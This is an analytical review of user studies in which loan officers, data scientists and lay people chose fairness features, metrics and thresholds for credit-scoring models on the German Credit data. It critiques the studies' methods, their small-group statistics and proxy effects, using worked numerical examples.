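Professionals may want different things from such a tool. Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Responsible AI*, held two workshops each with six loan officers and six data scientists from an Italian bank, using 1,000 real loan applications with the names removed. Of the 37 requirements they drew up, 25 came from both groups, ten from data scientists only and two from loan officers only. The table gives the main ones.

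| Area | Both groups | One group only |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Distributions, missing data, fairness metrics for protected features | Data scientists: where the data came from and whether it is subjective |
| Relationships | Acceptance rates for subgroups, new features such as affordability, their own metrics | Data scientists: ways to convert data and fill gaps |
| Changing the model | Adjusting cut-offs and weights, removing features | Data scientists: automatic tuning for fairness and accuracy. Loan officers: a way to report questionable features to data scientists |
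| Causes | A graph of how features affect each other, with an explanation of its origin | – |
| Individual cases | Similar cases side by side, distance from the cut-off | Loan officers: the effect of changing an applicant's details |
| The model | How it works, who built it and why they built it that way | – |

Loan officers thought about fairness mainly in terms of individuals. They asked, for example, why someone who can afford a loan should get a different answer for a car than for healthcare. Data scientists preferred group metrics, and one asked how anyone could establish that two people are similar.

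Nakao and colleagues then built a prototype, FairHIL, which meets many of these requirements but doesn't let users change the model. Eight loan officers and nine data scientists tried it in one-hour think-aloud sessions. All found the causal graph easy to understand, and they paid more attention to relationships between features than to the fairness metrics. Several asked how the metrics worked and when a value would indicate discrimination. Half the loan officers misunderstood "sensitive feature", often taking it to mean any feature that matters to the decision.

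The sessions are better evidence of what users like than of what the tool helps them find. The researchers did not measure whether anyone detected real unfairness. An algorithm had inferred the causal graph from data, so the graph could be wrong even if users liked it. No loan applicants took part. Loan officers could not choose a metric, because Nakao and colleagues gave them only demographic parity to keep the screen simple.

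Seven data scientists and four loan officers said they would use FairHIL's formula builder. The data scientists wanted to add missing metrics. The loan officers wanted to define affordability and accept every applicant who met that definition, whatever their age or nationality. Their rule would treat people with similar finances the same way but, as with conditional statistical parity, could leave discrimination in pay undetected.

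## Pairing each feature with a metric in a credit-rating study

Cheng and colleagues asked people to judge three criteria. In *I think this is fair*, Luo and colleagues had participants do more of an auditor's job by choosing the features, metrics and thresholds.

### The three tasks

The researchers recruited 30 people through social media and university channels, none of whom had trained or worked in AI development. The analysis covers 26 of them, of whom 18 were in their twenties, 25 had a degree and 11 had applied for a loan. Each person spent about 110 minutes with a researcher, thinking aloud while using an extended version of FEE and the German Credit data. Nobody learned how the model would have rated them, because people tend to see a system as fairer when it decides in their favour.

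1. **Features (about 20 minutes).** The researcher asked, "Which features do you consider crucial for assessing AI fairness?" Participants ticked features and dragged them into order. They could look through 200 test cases, a chart of the features that most influenced the model, and a graph of how features affect each other.
2. **Metrics and thresholds (about 55 minutes).** For each feature, participants chose one of eight metrics or described their own. They then set a threshold between 0% and 100%.
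3. **Re-ranking (about 10 minutes).** The researcher explained that metrics can conflict and invited participants to reorder their feature-metric pairs.

Participants could do all this, but not easily. Nine of the 30 said that understanding the metrics took a lot of time and effort, and one found it hard to remember and compare the different types. On the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, 26 participants gave the prototype an average of 61.83, below the usual benchmark of 68. Luo and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to the questions about needing support, since they had designed the tool for use with a researcher present. That support is also the method's main drawback, because 30 sessions of 110 minutes add up to 55 hours with a researcher present.

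Luo and colleagues say that hearing participants reason aloud let them verify that all of them understood the metrics. But they did not test comprehension as Saha and colleagues did, and some of the reasons participants gave fit more than one metric.

### Two readings of the first question

Four of the 30 participants interpreted the opening question differently from the rest. They thought a loan decision was fair if it depended on whether the applicant could afford the loan, so they chose features that a lender should use, such as the credit amount and existing credits, and left out gender because a lender should ignore it. The other 26 chose features on which they didn't want the model to discriminate, so most of them listed gender and none listed the credit amount. Two people who agreed on how a bank should lend could therefore choose opposite features.

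Luo and colleagues excluded the four because the tool's metrics measure a model's results, while these participants cared about what the model bases its decisions on. Excluding them makes the remaining lists easier to compare, but it also raises gender's share from 21 of 30 lists (70%) to 21 of 26 (81%). Credit amount is the only one of the 20 features that none of the remaining 26 participants chose, yet it was among the features the excluded participants favoured.

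The two groups aren't clearly separate, either. One participant who stayed in the analysis ranked instalment plans, checking account, property, savings, job and credit history above age and foreign-worker status. These higher-ranked features could be ones that shouldn't count against people, or ones the model should use.

Another three participants wanted the model not to receive certain features at all, an approach called unawareness. The researchers kept these people in the study but dropped the six features concerned from their results. In total, seven of the 30 participants held a view about at least some features that the researchers judged their metrics could not express. An organisation that offered the public only a list of metrics might never hear from such people, or might record an answer they didn't mean.

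### What participants wanted to protect

The 26 participants each chose between one and 11 features, with an average of 6.15. The table shows the six most popular features and their places in the final rankings.

| Feature | Chose it | Ranked it in the top three | Ranked it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 21 | 18 | 14 |
| Foreign worker | 21 | 11 | 2 |
| Age | 20 | 13 | 2 |
| Telephone | 15 | 8 | 4 |
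| Dependents | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| Purpose of the loan | 10 | 8 | 0 |

Luo and colleagues contrast these lists with the two or three features that experts usually test, and 25 of the 26 participants combined protected or sensitive features with unprotected ones. But no experts took part in the study, so the comparison is with published work. A data scientist given 20 tick boxes and no deadline might also select more than three features.

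The most common reason for choosing a protected or sensitive feature, given by 16 participants, was that it has nothing to do with repaying a loan. Twelve objected to judging people by inherent traits or social labels. Participants also considered relevance when choosing unprotected features. Eight said that a model shouldn't prejudge people's choices, such as what they want the money for.

Participants' personal experience may have influenced how high they ranked foreign-worker status. Only three of the 26 were British, and one participant said that newcomers like themselves don't know the local loan system and shouldn't suffer for it. Such influence is to be expected when a study consults people partly for their experience, but a sample with fewer migrants might have ranked the feature lower.

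Some participants also misunderstood the features they were judging. One dismissed the telephone feature as "nonsense" because it seemed to record whether someone had left a phone number. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release of the dataset, it records whether the borrower had a landline registered in their own name in the 1970s, which may have indicated their means or how settled they were. Another participant read a chart as showing that most applicants had one dependent and a few had two, and reasoned that since everyone has a family, it shouldn't count against anyone. But the ones and twos are codes for two ranges. Participants could still be right that neither feature should decide a loan. The mistakes matter more if a bank wants to use their answers to decide what to test.

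Ten of the 26 participants changed their lists in the third task. Nine changed the order, eight of them by moving a single feature, and one replaced credit history with age. Of those who moved something up, five chose an unprotected feature and three a protected or sensitive one. Luo and colleagues see this as evidence that priorities are dynamic. Most of the changes were small, though, and the usual reason was again that a feature had little to do with credit. Participants saw a list of their pairs and some guidance on ranking, but not how much of one pair they would have to give up to satisfy another, so the task provides little evidence of the trade-offs they would make between conflicting metrics.

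### Which metrics they chose

The participants selected 160 features and paired 128 of them with a metric. Ten people left the other 32 unpaired, including one who chose ten features but assigned metrics to only three. They may have run out of time or energy, or thought the remaining features didn't matter much.

The totals look different when each person counts once per metric. The last column comes from the individual results that Luo and colleagues published.

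| Metric | Pairs | People who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness (flip test) | 31 | 13 |
| Custom | 28 | 10 |
| Equal opportunity | 20 | 6 |
| Conditional statistical parity | 18 | 10 |
| Consistency | 18 | 8 |
| Equalized odds | 10 | 5 |
| Predictive equality | 2 | 2 |
| Outcome test | 1 | 1 |
| Demographic parity | 0 | 0 |

Two participants made 14 of the 20 choices of equal opportunity, so it ranks third among the pairs largely because of them. Counterfactual fairness, which ranks first, has wider support. Most custom metrics combined existing ones, and most of those combinations included counterfactual fairness. Of the 26 participants, 20 used it for at least one feature, alone or in a combination.

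No participant in the credit-rating study chose demographic parity, although it fitted the choices of most participants in the experiment by Srivastava and colleagues. Participants in the credit-rating study read explanations of the metrics, while Srivastava's compared two algorithms without seeing any definitions. Unlike Srivastava's participants, they could also choose conditional statistical parity, which allows for differences in factors such as savings.

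Luo and colleagues report that 20 participants switched metrics between features and six used the same one throughout. The individual results seem to show 19 who switched. Six used one metric or combination for several features, and a seventh assigned a metric to only one feature and so had nothing to switch between. Either way, a large majority switched. One participant used a different metric for each of four features:

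- **Credit history:** consistency
- **Purpose:** a combination of the outcome test and counterfactual fairness
- **Foreign worker:** equal opportunity
- **Gender:** conditional statistical parity

The procedure may have encouraged participants to switch metrics, because they were asked about each feature separately and shown the full list of metrics every time. Someone who gave the same answer six times might have felt they weren't doing the task properly. A fairer test would also let participants choose one metric for the whole model and measure how many still wanted exceptions.

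### Reasons for particular pairings

The next table shows how thin the evidence is for any particular pairing.

| Feature | People who assigned a metric | Most common | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 19 | Custom (7) | Counterfactual fairness (5) |
| Age | 18 | Counterfactual fairness (5) | Custom (4) |
| Foreign worker | 18 | Equalized odds (5) | Counterfactual fairness (4) |
| Telephone | 12 | Counterfactual fairness (6) | Custom, consistency (2 each) |
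| Dependents | 10 | Conditional statistical parity, custom (3 each) | Counterfactual fairness (2) |

Telephone is the only feature with a clear favourite metric. For age and foreign-worker status, one person changing their mind could produce a tie. People's reasons for their choices are more informative than the rankings.

Participants considered age and telephone irrelevant and wanted to remove their influence. One said that changing an applicant's age "shouldn't change things" and that the point was to treat people the same. The flip test closely matches this reasoning.

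Participants who chose equalized odds for foreign workers liked it because it covers both good and bad credit risks. One of them said that applicants, "regardless good credit or bad credit", should have the same chance of approval as people in the native population. This could mean that foreigners should have the same chance as natives in the same risk group, which is equalized odds. It could also mean that the two populations should have the same approval rate regardless of credit, which is demographic parity. A follow-up question with numbers would have helped clarify which the participant meant.

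Three participants chose conditional statistical parity for the dependents feature. One imagined owning the bank and said they would also need to check the salary or savings of an applicant with many dependents. That is a sensible way to assess a loan, but the metric tests whether a set of decisions is fair, by comparing approval rates for people with more and fewer dependents who have similar savings.

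Participants also said that grouping people by such features was more objective than grouping them by their ground-truth labels. This idea may have come from the tool's explanation of conditional statistical parity, which was written as a first-person reason for choosing the metric ("I hope that for applicants with same conditions…") and included a preference for looking at customers' specific traits over whether their credit was good or bad. A participant who repeats that argument may agree with it, but the researchers can't tell whether the participant would have thought of it independently.

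Participants most often built their own metric for gender. Two combined counterfactual fairness with consistency, and two combined it with equal opportunity. Gender was also the feature that most participants ranked first, so they may have wanted more than one kind of protection for the feature they cared about most.

### What a strict threshold means

Average thresholds for the leading pairs were low:

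| Pair | People | Average threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign worker, equalized odds | 5 | 3.2% |
| Dependents, conditional statistical parity | 3 | 3.5% |
| Telephone, counterfactual fairness | 6 | 4.75% |
| Age, counterfactual fairness | 5 | 6% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that participants were stricter than the 10% and 80% conventions, but individual thresholds varied widely around the averages. The six thresholds for telephone were 0%, 0.5%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 10%. At least six of the 26 participants accepted more than 10% for some pair. About eight seem to have given the same figure for every pair, from 0.5% for one participant to 40% for another. Their figures probably reflect a general attitude to unfairness rather than a judgement about age or telephones.

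The wording also favoured low answers. The researcher described 0% as a perfectly fair result and said that the higher the figure, "the more unfairness you are saying you can live with". Few people want to say they can live with unfairness, and the tool showed no downside to refusing. If participants had seen that cutting a gap from 10% to 3% meant refusing some creditworthy applicants or raising interest rates, some might have chosen differently. Any who still chose low figures would have given much stronger evidence of strictness.

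Nor does the same percentage mean the same thing for different metrics. On 200 test cases, a threshold of 5% allows the following:

| Metric | What 5% allows |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | Ten people whose decision would change if the feature changed |
| Consistency | 50 opposite decisions in 1,000 comparisons between applicants and their nearest neighbours |
| Equal opportunity | A five-point gap between groups in the approval of good risks |
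| Equalized odds | A gap of up to five points for good risks and up to five for bad risks |
| Conditional statistical parity | A five-point gap among people who share some feature, such as length of employment |

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds may not be comparable and suggest scaling all metrics from 0 to 1. That would make the numbers look alike, but ten people losing a loan because of their age is still not equivalent to a five-point gap between groups. A bank would have to ask about each metric in terms of what happens to applicants.

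Small groups create a further problem. The prototype's screen for gender and employment shows these results:

| Length of employment | Men approved | Women approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 4 years | 74 of 81 (91%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 2 points |
| 1 to 4 years | 33 of 41 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | Under 1 point |
| Less than 1 year or unemployed | 17 of 23 (74%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 6 points |

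With a threshold of 5%, the model fails in the bottom row. Approving one more man there would shrink the gap to less than two points, and the model would pass. Single decisions also matter when comparing age groups. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) counts 190 people aged 25 or under among the 1,000 borrowers, so a test set of 200 would have about 38, and slightly fewer under 25. Changing one decision about these younger borrowers would move their approval rate by nearly three points.

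A bank presumably wants to know how its model will treat future applicants, not just these 200. Adding up the rows gives approval rates of 86% for men and 84% for women, but with only 145 men and 55 women, the margin of error on that two-point gap is about 11 points either way. The bank therefore can't tell whether the model has no gap or one large enough to fail the 10% convention. To measure the gap to within three points, it would need about 1,100 people in each group.

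The pair with the strictest average is also the hardest to measure. The reversed codes for foreign workers in German Credit don't affect calculations, as Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) explain in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, but they can mislead anyone who interprets the results. For example, *Walk a Mile in Their Shoes* (2022) reports that 69% of foreign workers have good credit and that 84% would be rated good if they were citizens with the same characteristics, and suggests that there may be discrimination. Since 70% of all the loans are good, the group at 69% must be the large one, which consists of people who were not foreign workers. The actual foreign workers are the small group, of whom 89%, or about 33 of 37, have good credit.

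That leaves about four foreign workers with bad credit in the entire dataset, and probably one or none in a test set of 200. Equalized odds requires a false positive rate for each group. With one such applicant, the rate can only be 0% or 100%, and with none it is undefined. The model approved 170 of the 200 applicants and was 76% accurate, so if 60 of the 200 had bad credit, it must have approved about 39 of those 60, or 65%. Whether it approved or rejected a single foreign worker with bad credit, the gap between the two groups' rates would be at least 35 points. The five participants who chose this pair set thresholds between 1% and 5%, which the model couldn't have met.

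Researchers already knew about this weakness in the data. *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* (2019) left foreign-worker status out of its first experiments because so few people in the data were foreign workers. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) includes the feature in experiments with tests that account for group size. A tool for lay people could similarly show a range instead of a single gap, or warn that a group is too small to test. The participants' low thresholds show that they care about foreign workers, but an auditor couldn't apply those thresholds to this data.

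### What the flip test misses

The flip test, the most popular metric, can be almost too easy to satisfy, whereas equalized odds for foreign workers was impossible to satisfy. The flip test requires no ground-truth labels and works for any feature, including trivial ones such as having a telephone. It also identifies individuals. The tool displayed applicants whose decision changed when the feature was changed, and anyone can understand a complaint like "she would have got the loan if she were 30."

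The prototype's model is a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each feature and converts the total into a probability of good credit. Suppose it approves anyone above 50%, and being 25 or over adds 0.3 to the total. If a 23-year-old applicant has a probability of 47%, changing their age to 25 would raise it to 54% and get them the loan. For another 23-year-old at 30%, the same change would raise the probability to only 37%, and they would still be refused. The model gives both applicants a lower probability because of their age, but the flip test counts only the first. The test therefore measures how many people are close enough to the cut-off for the feature to decide their case, and can understate how much weight the model gives the feature.

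A lender can also pass by removing the feature from its model. Imagine a lender whose model doesn't receive age and approves everyone who has been in their job for more than a year. It has 100 applicants under 25 and 100 who are older.

| | Under 25 | 25 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy, approved | 30 of 60 | 72 of 80 |
| Not creditworthy, approved | 10 of 40 | 13 of 20 |
| All approved | 40 of 100 | 85 of 100 |

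Changing an applicant's age alters none of the 200 decisions, so the lender satisfies counterfactual fairness even at a threshold of 0%. Yet older applicants are more than twice as likely to get a loan, and half of the young people who would have repaid are refused, compared with a tenth of the older ones. Time in a job is related to age, so the model can disadvantage young people without using their age. The causal version of counterfactual fairness could detect this, but participants didn't have it.

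Some of them might still call this lender fair. If time in a job is a proper ground for a decision, treating people the same means applying the rule to everyone, and young applicants will qualify once they have worked longer. For the telephone, people may have wanted only to remove its influence. If so, the bank doesn't need a metric, because it can leave the feature out. The three participants who favoured unawareness asked for this. Luo and colleagues dropped their answers on those features, but counted anyone who chose the flip test with a threshold of 0% as preferring counterfactual fairness.

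The study can't show how many participants would accept the gap in the example. For gender, the approval rates in the test data were only two points apart, so participants didn't see how far a flip test and a group metric can diverge. A researcher could find out by showing participants a model that passes the flip test but approves 40% of one group and 85% of the other. Participants who combined counterfactual fairness with equal opportunity had in effect rejected the gap already, because their combined metric would fail the lender in the example, which approves 50% of creditworthy young applicants and 90% of creditworthy older ones.

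## Criteria that people build for themselves

Some participants in the credit-rating study by Luo and colleagues built their own metrics, and others held views that none of the study's metrics could express. A follow-up study by some of the same researchers, *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, starts with people's own ideas of fairness and helps them turn these into tests that a program can run.

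### From an idea to a test

The 18 participants had no training or work experience in AI. Eleven had a master's degree, and 12 had been approved for a loan. Each spent about 95 minutes with a researcher, thinking aloud while working with the German Credit data and a logistic regression.

The researcher began by explaining the features, the model, how much each feature influenced it, and which features the law protects. Next came the question "What does fairness mean to you?" Participants answered in their own words, then received cards explaining the eight usual metrics, which the researcher described as examples that might help them quantify their ideas. They built their criteria with a prototype that had four parts:

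- **Use a metric:** choose a feature, decide which of its values mark a protected group, and pick one of the eight metrics.
- **Combine metrics:** join several with AND or OR, put them in order of priority, or give them weights.
- **Build a formula:** define a new probability from predictions, ground-truth labels and features.
- **Set rules on features:** require, for example, that gender contribute nothing or that credit history count for more than purpose.

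When the prototype couldn't handle an idea, the participant explained or sketched it and the researcher wrote the code on the spot. Everyone then saw how the model scored.

The researchers divide the process into two phases. In the first, 15 of the 18 participants looked through the features and 16 thought about possible biases. Most imagined themselves in someone else's position, but five drew on their own disadvantages, including one who had been rejected for being an immigrant. All 18 picked features that mattered to them, and 13 chose how to divide the features' values into groups. One protected applicants under 25 and over 65, whereas researchers usually protect only the young.

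In the second phase, participants turned these ideas into metrics and set thresholds, mostly between 0% and 20%. Two people used several levels, such as "partially fair", instead of a single cut-off. Thirteen also decided how to reach an overall verdict. Eight required a certain number of criteria to pass, and the other five required only the most important ones to pass.

Afterwards, participants averaged 88.9 out of 100 on a ten-question multiple-choice quiz about fairness concepts. This suggests they followed the explanations, but not necessarily that they could predict what their own criteria would do. They rated their workload at an average of 7.00 out of 21 on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. That average is lowered by physical demand, which is bound to be low at a computer and averaged 2.72. Mental demand averaged 11.89 and effort 10.61. One participant rated mental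 demand at 20 and effort at 21 but had an overall score of only 8.17.

### The 47 criteria

Participants created between one and five criteria each.

| How they built it | Criteria | People |
|---|---|---|
| One existing metric | 15 | 8 |
| Several existing metrics combined | 8 | 6 |
| New outcome metric | 6 | 5 |
| Rules on how the model uses features | 18 | 12 |

Of the 15 criteria that used a single existing metric, 13 concerned unprotected features, one concerned age and one concerned gender. Several participants dealt with gender through a combined metric or a rule, so the low count here doesn't mean that they cared little about it.

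The researchers count the other 32 criteria as self-defined and conclude that people strongly prefer to define their own. But eight of the 32 combine existing metrics, ten exclude features, which is unawareness, and three use the false negative rate, a standard statistic. That leaves 11 without a familiar equivalent. Participants asked for feature exclusion and an overall error rate even though neither the cards nor the prototype offered them, which is better evidence for letting people go beyond a list.

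The false negative rate is the share of creditworthy applicants the model rejects. In the loan example, it is 18 out of 90, or 20%. Unlike a group metric, it would reveal a model that treats everyone equally badly, a problem one participant complained about in the bail experiment by Harrison and colleagues. But it doesn't show who bears the errors, and a bank could reduce it to zero by approving everyone.

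All eight combinations joined their metrics with AND. Three paired counterfactual fairness with demographic parity, which nobody in the earlier credit study had chosen on its own. One participant applied this pair to gender, requiring that changing an applicant's gender not change the decision and that men and women have equal approval rates. A lender that ignores gender but uses features that put women at a disadvantage can fail the second condition. The first condition prevents the lender from closing the gap with a lower cut-off for women, so the lender would have to change how it treats everyone.

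One participant's idea was about priority rather than equality, so a metric that requires equal rates can't express it. The participant said that of two otherwise identical applicants, the one borrowing for a business should come before the one buying a television. In the earlier study, eight people had said that a model shouldn't prejudge such choices.

### Unskilled workers

One participant wanted creditworthy unskilled workers to have the same chance of a loan as other creditworthy applicants:

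P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, job = unskilled) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, job = any other)

This is equal opportunity applied to a person's job, a feature that experts rarely test. It shows when a bank turns down reliable cleaners more often than reliable managers, whether the model uses the job itself or something related to it, such as savings.

The criterion's weakness is that "any other" puts managers and unemployed people in the same group. Suppose the model approves 80% of creditworthy unskilled workers, and the comparison group has 100 creditworthy people, ten of them unemployed. If the model approves two of those ten and 78 of the other 90, the group's rate is also 80%, so the model passes even though it refuses eight of the ten creditworthy unemployed applicants. The criterion also permits a large gap in overall approval rates if a smaller share of unskilled workers is creditworthy.

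### Foreign workers and short loans

Another participant compared foreign workers with everyone else, but only among bad risks who wanted short loans:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, duration ≤ 24 months, foreign worker) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, duration ≤ 24 months, not foreign worker)

Under the participant's criterion, a bank that sometimes lends to people who won't repay a short loan should make that mistake equally often for locals and foreign workers. The researchers call this an improvement on predictive equality, and it can reveal a disparity that predictive equality hides. Suppose a bank approves 40% of local bad risks for short loans and 10% for long ones, and does the reverse for foreign workers. If the bad risks in each group apply for short and long loans in equal numbers, both overall rates are 25% and predictive equality holds. The participant's criterion would show that the bank approves bad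 risks for short loans four times as often when they are local.

It wouldn't reveal anything about long loans, however, or about good risks. A bank could refuse every creditworthy foreign worker and still pass.

The data can't support the test either. The study's version of German Credit has the codes for this feature reversed, so the tiny group is the one labelled "not foreign", with only about four bad risks in the dataset. When a group was missing from the data, the researchers added synthetic applicants generated with a Gaussian copula, which imitates the distribution of each feature and the correlations between features. With only four real cases to imitate, synthetic bad risks labelled "not foreign" would mostly reflect patterns among other borrowers. A participant might see a precise gap between the groups that depends almost entirely on synthetic applicants.

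### Rules on feature weights

A third participant set five rules for the model's weights, written here as ω:

- ω(credit history) ≠ 0
- ω(savings) ≠ 0
- ω(gender) = 0
- ω(age) = 0
- ω(credit history) > ω(every other feature)

Some participants set procedural rules for the model, such as using financial information, ignoring gender and age, and relying most on credit history. These rules can catch a model that directly penalises young applicants, and people can check them without ground-truth labels, which matters to those who distrust the labels. One participant ranked a procedural rule above accuracy because the bank staff whose decisions the model was matching might have been biased.

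But the rules are less precise than they look. A weight of 0.001 on savings satisfies "not zero" but has practically no effect. A weight's size also depends on the units. A weight of 0.02 per year of age looks small beside 0.5 for having savings, but between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old it adds up to 0.8. Credit history has several categories, and a logistic regression normally gives each its own weight, so someone must decide how to combine them. The published formula also compares weights with their signs, so a feature with a weight of −2 would rank below credit history at 0.5, although it has more influence on the decision.

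Another difficulty is that the formula requires all five rules to hold, but the prototype reports the percentage that do. A model scores 80% whether it breaks only the rule against using gender or only the rule that requires using savings. With a threshold of 25%, the prototype would rate both models as fair.

*Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) proposes a measure that uses feature attributions instead of raw weights. Feature attributions estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular decision, and the measure uses them to check whether a model reaches its decisions about two groups in the same way. A bank could use this with models more complex than a logistic regression. But the measure tests for equal treatment of groups, so the participant couldn't use it to find out whether credit history counts for more than everything else.

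### Why removing a feature may not remove its influence

Nine participants said the model shouldn't use certain features at all, and eight said some features could go in but should contribute little or nothing. Both requests are subject to the proxy problem, because a correlated feature can take the place of the unwanted one, as time in a job did for age in the flip-test example.

Suppose a lender has records of 200 past borrowers. Their repayment depends only on age, but the older borrowers are more likely to have been in their jobs for over a year.

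| | In job over a year | In job a year or less |
|---|---|---|
| 25 and over | 80 people, 80% repaid | 20 people, 80% repaid |
| Under 25 | 30 people, 60% repaid | 70 people, 60% repaid |

A model trained on both features gives age a weight of 20 percentage points and time in job a weight of zero. The lender then removes age and retrains the model. Of the 110 people who had been in their jobs for over a year, 82 repaid, or 75%. Of the other 90, 58 repaid, or 64%. Time in job now has a weight of about ten points, only because it is related to age. If the lender approves anyone with a predicted repayment rate above 70%, it approves 80 of the 100 older applicants and 30 of the 100 younger ones.

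Removing age still made a difference, because the original model would have approved every older applicant and no younger ones at the same cut-off. But some of age's influence remains, and the new model also refuses 20 older people for a reason unrelated to whether they will repay.

The lender could instead train the model with age included and then set the weight on age to zero. Time in job would keep its weight of zero, and everyone would get the same prediction. Both models satisfy the rule ω(age) = 0, but only the second is free of age's influence. The lender needs age data to build the second model, so a participant who wants banks not to collect such data may be ruling out the better remedy. Even with this model, younger applicants would still get fewer loans if time in job did predict repayment independently of age.

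Correlated features also make weights easy to manipulate. If two features carry the same information, a model can put all the weight on one or divide it between them without changing any decision. In *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025) warn of "fairwashing", in which someone produces an equivalent model that appears to depend little on sensitive features.

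Whether a lender should exclude a feature therefore depends on the data. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) provides a statistical test of whether full exclusion is the best choice, given how much the designer values accuracy and small gaps between groups. Such a test could start from a participant's rule, and an outcome metric could measure the effect of the exclusion. Eight of the 18 participants had created both kinds of criteria.

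### Which features people consider fair

In *Explaining Models* (2019), too, participants often named the features a model used as their reason for calling it fair or unfair. Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues had already argued in *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* that researchers should assess both a model's results and how it reaches its decisions.

In a later paper, *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues define process fairness as the share of people who accept every feature the model uses. Adding a feature cannot raise this score. If 80% of people accept each of three features, the share who accept all three can range from 40%, if different people object to each feature, to 80%, if the same people object to all three.

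The researchers surveyed 200 Mechanical Turk workers about nine features for predicting reoffending, and another 200 about 30 features for predicting whether someone stopped by New York police has an illegal weapon. For each feature, they asked whether using it was fair, whether it would be fair if it made predictions more accurate, and whether it would be fair if it made one group more likely to be wrongly labelled high risk. More people accepted a feature if it improved accuracy, and far fewer accepted it if it increased this disparity between groups. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) still presents these three criteria as definitions of procedural fairness.

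They then trained a model on each of the 512 possible sets of the nine features. Sets that more people accepted tended to produce smaller gaps in error rates between white and non-white defendants, which is some reassurance that the accepted features weren't acting as proxies for race. But these models were also less accurate, which may explain some of the smaller gaps, since a model that makes the same prediction for everyone has no gap. Age was the hardest case because it improved accuracy sharply but many people objected to it.

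In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) surveyed 576 people to study why they object to using some kinds of information in bail decisions. They asked about ten kinds from the COMPAS questionnaire. None directly records race or gender, yet a majority of the Mechanical Turk sample called five of the ten unfair to use. While 95% accepted the current charges, only 21% accepted education and behaviour at school.

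Participants also rated each feature on eight properties, such as whether it is relevant, private or a matter of choice. Relevance mattered most. Each extra point of relevance on a seven-point scale multiplied the odds of calling a feature fair by 2.47, enough to raise a 50% chance to 71%. The two properties that make a feature a troublesome proxy had no significant effect: whether belonging to a protected group causes the feature, and whether using it harms such groups.

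The earlier surveys, where people turned against features that increased disparity, told respondents about the disparity. This one left them to judge it for themselves, so its result doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier ones. Respondents disagreed widely about which features had these two properties. People may care about proxies but be unable to recognise them, which would explain why someone removes gender as irrelevant but leaves in a feature that stands in for it. The prototype in the 2026 study wouldn't have helped, because for a procedural rule it showed participants only whether the model complied, not how the exclusion affected anyone's chance of a loan.

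Most of this evidence is about American criminal justice. The 2021 review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* also names relevance, reliability and a causal link to the outcome as the properties that matter most to people. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues, 2020) cites a study by Albach and Wright that found mostly consistent judgements across six kinds of decision, including loans. In its own survey of 329 people, left-leaning respondents rated features as less fair than right-leaning respondents did, but both groups ranked the features in much the same order.

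But people don't always want sensitive features removed. Simson and colleagues let 517 visitors to a music website make design choices for a model that predicts whether low-income Americans have public health insurance. Participants could remove race, sex, both or neither, and the two most common sets of choices kept both features.

### How much comes from the researcher

Participants in the 2026 study had help at every stage. They learned about the model's features and about legally protected ones before anyone asked what fairness meant to them, so it isn't surprising that their answers focused on features. They also saw the eight metrics before writing any formulas, and 23 of the 47 criteria use those metrics. The researchers say feedback from their pilot showed that the examples helped people understand without influencing what they created. A comparison group that never saw the examples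 would be a better test of whether they had an influence.

The researchers also had to code at least the ten exclusion rules and the three false negative rates, because the prototype supported neither. Participants checked and confirmed the results. The ideas for these criteria probably came from the participants, since the tool hadn't suggested them, but the precise wording may not be theirs.

The criterion for foreign workers shows how a translation can go wrong. The paper describes it as covering loans of up to one year, but the formula covers 0 to 24 months. This may be a slip in the write-up. If it happened during the session, the participant confirmed a criterion that covers loans they hadn't mentioned. Few people without technical training would notice such an error in a formula. A researcher could instead show the participant two sets of loan decisions, one that passes the criterion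 and one that fails, and ask which is fairer. If the participant picks the set that fails, the formula doesn't yet express what they meant.

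## Why choices of metric shift with context

Demographic parity fits most participants' choices in one experiment, but nobody chose it in another. Researchers usually attribute such differences to context, which can mean the feature under test, the kind of decision, the stakes, the country, the information people see, or how the researcher asks the question. The evidence is much better for some of these factors than for others.

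### The feature and the kind of decision

The credit-rating study by Luo and colleagues best isolates the effect of the feature, because most participants switched metrics between features while the model, data and tool stayed the same. The procedure may have encouraged them to switch, but many also gave reasons.

The largest source on how the kind of decision affects the choice of metric is the four-country survey. Sasaki and colleagues asked each participant to choose a metric for three decisions. In the first, a company hires salespeople from a pool in which men outnumber women and have sold more on average. In the second, a teacher gives awards for art projects, knowing that pupils whose parents are artists may have had help. In the third, a manager gives mid-year awards to sales staff; men again outnumber women, but women sell more. The options were equal numbers, demographic parity,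 equal opportunity, equalized odds and "adopt a different rule".

Sasaki and colleagues conclude that the decision had only a small influence, because 30% to 40% of people in each country gave the same answer all three times. The table compares their results with random choice among the four metrics.

| Answers | China | France | Japan | US | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all three decisions | 37% | 35% | 40% | 30% | 6% |
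| Same for hiring and staff awards | 52% | 48% | 55% | 44% | 25% |
| Different for all three | 14% | 15% | 15% | 19% | 38% |

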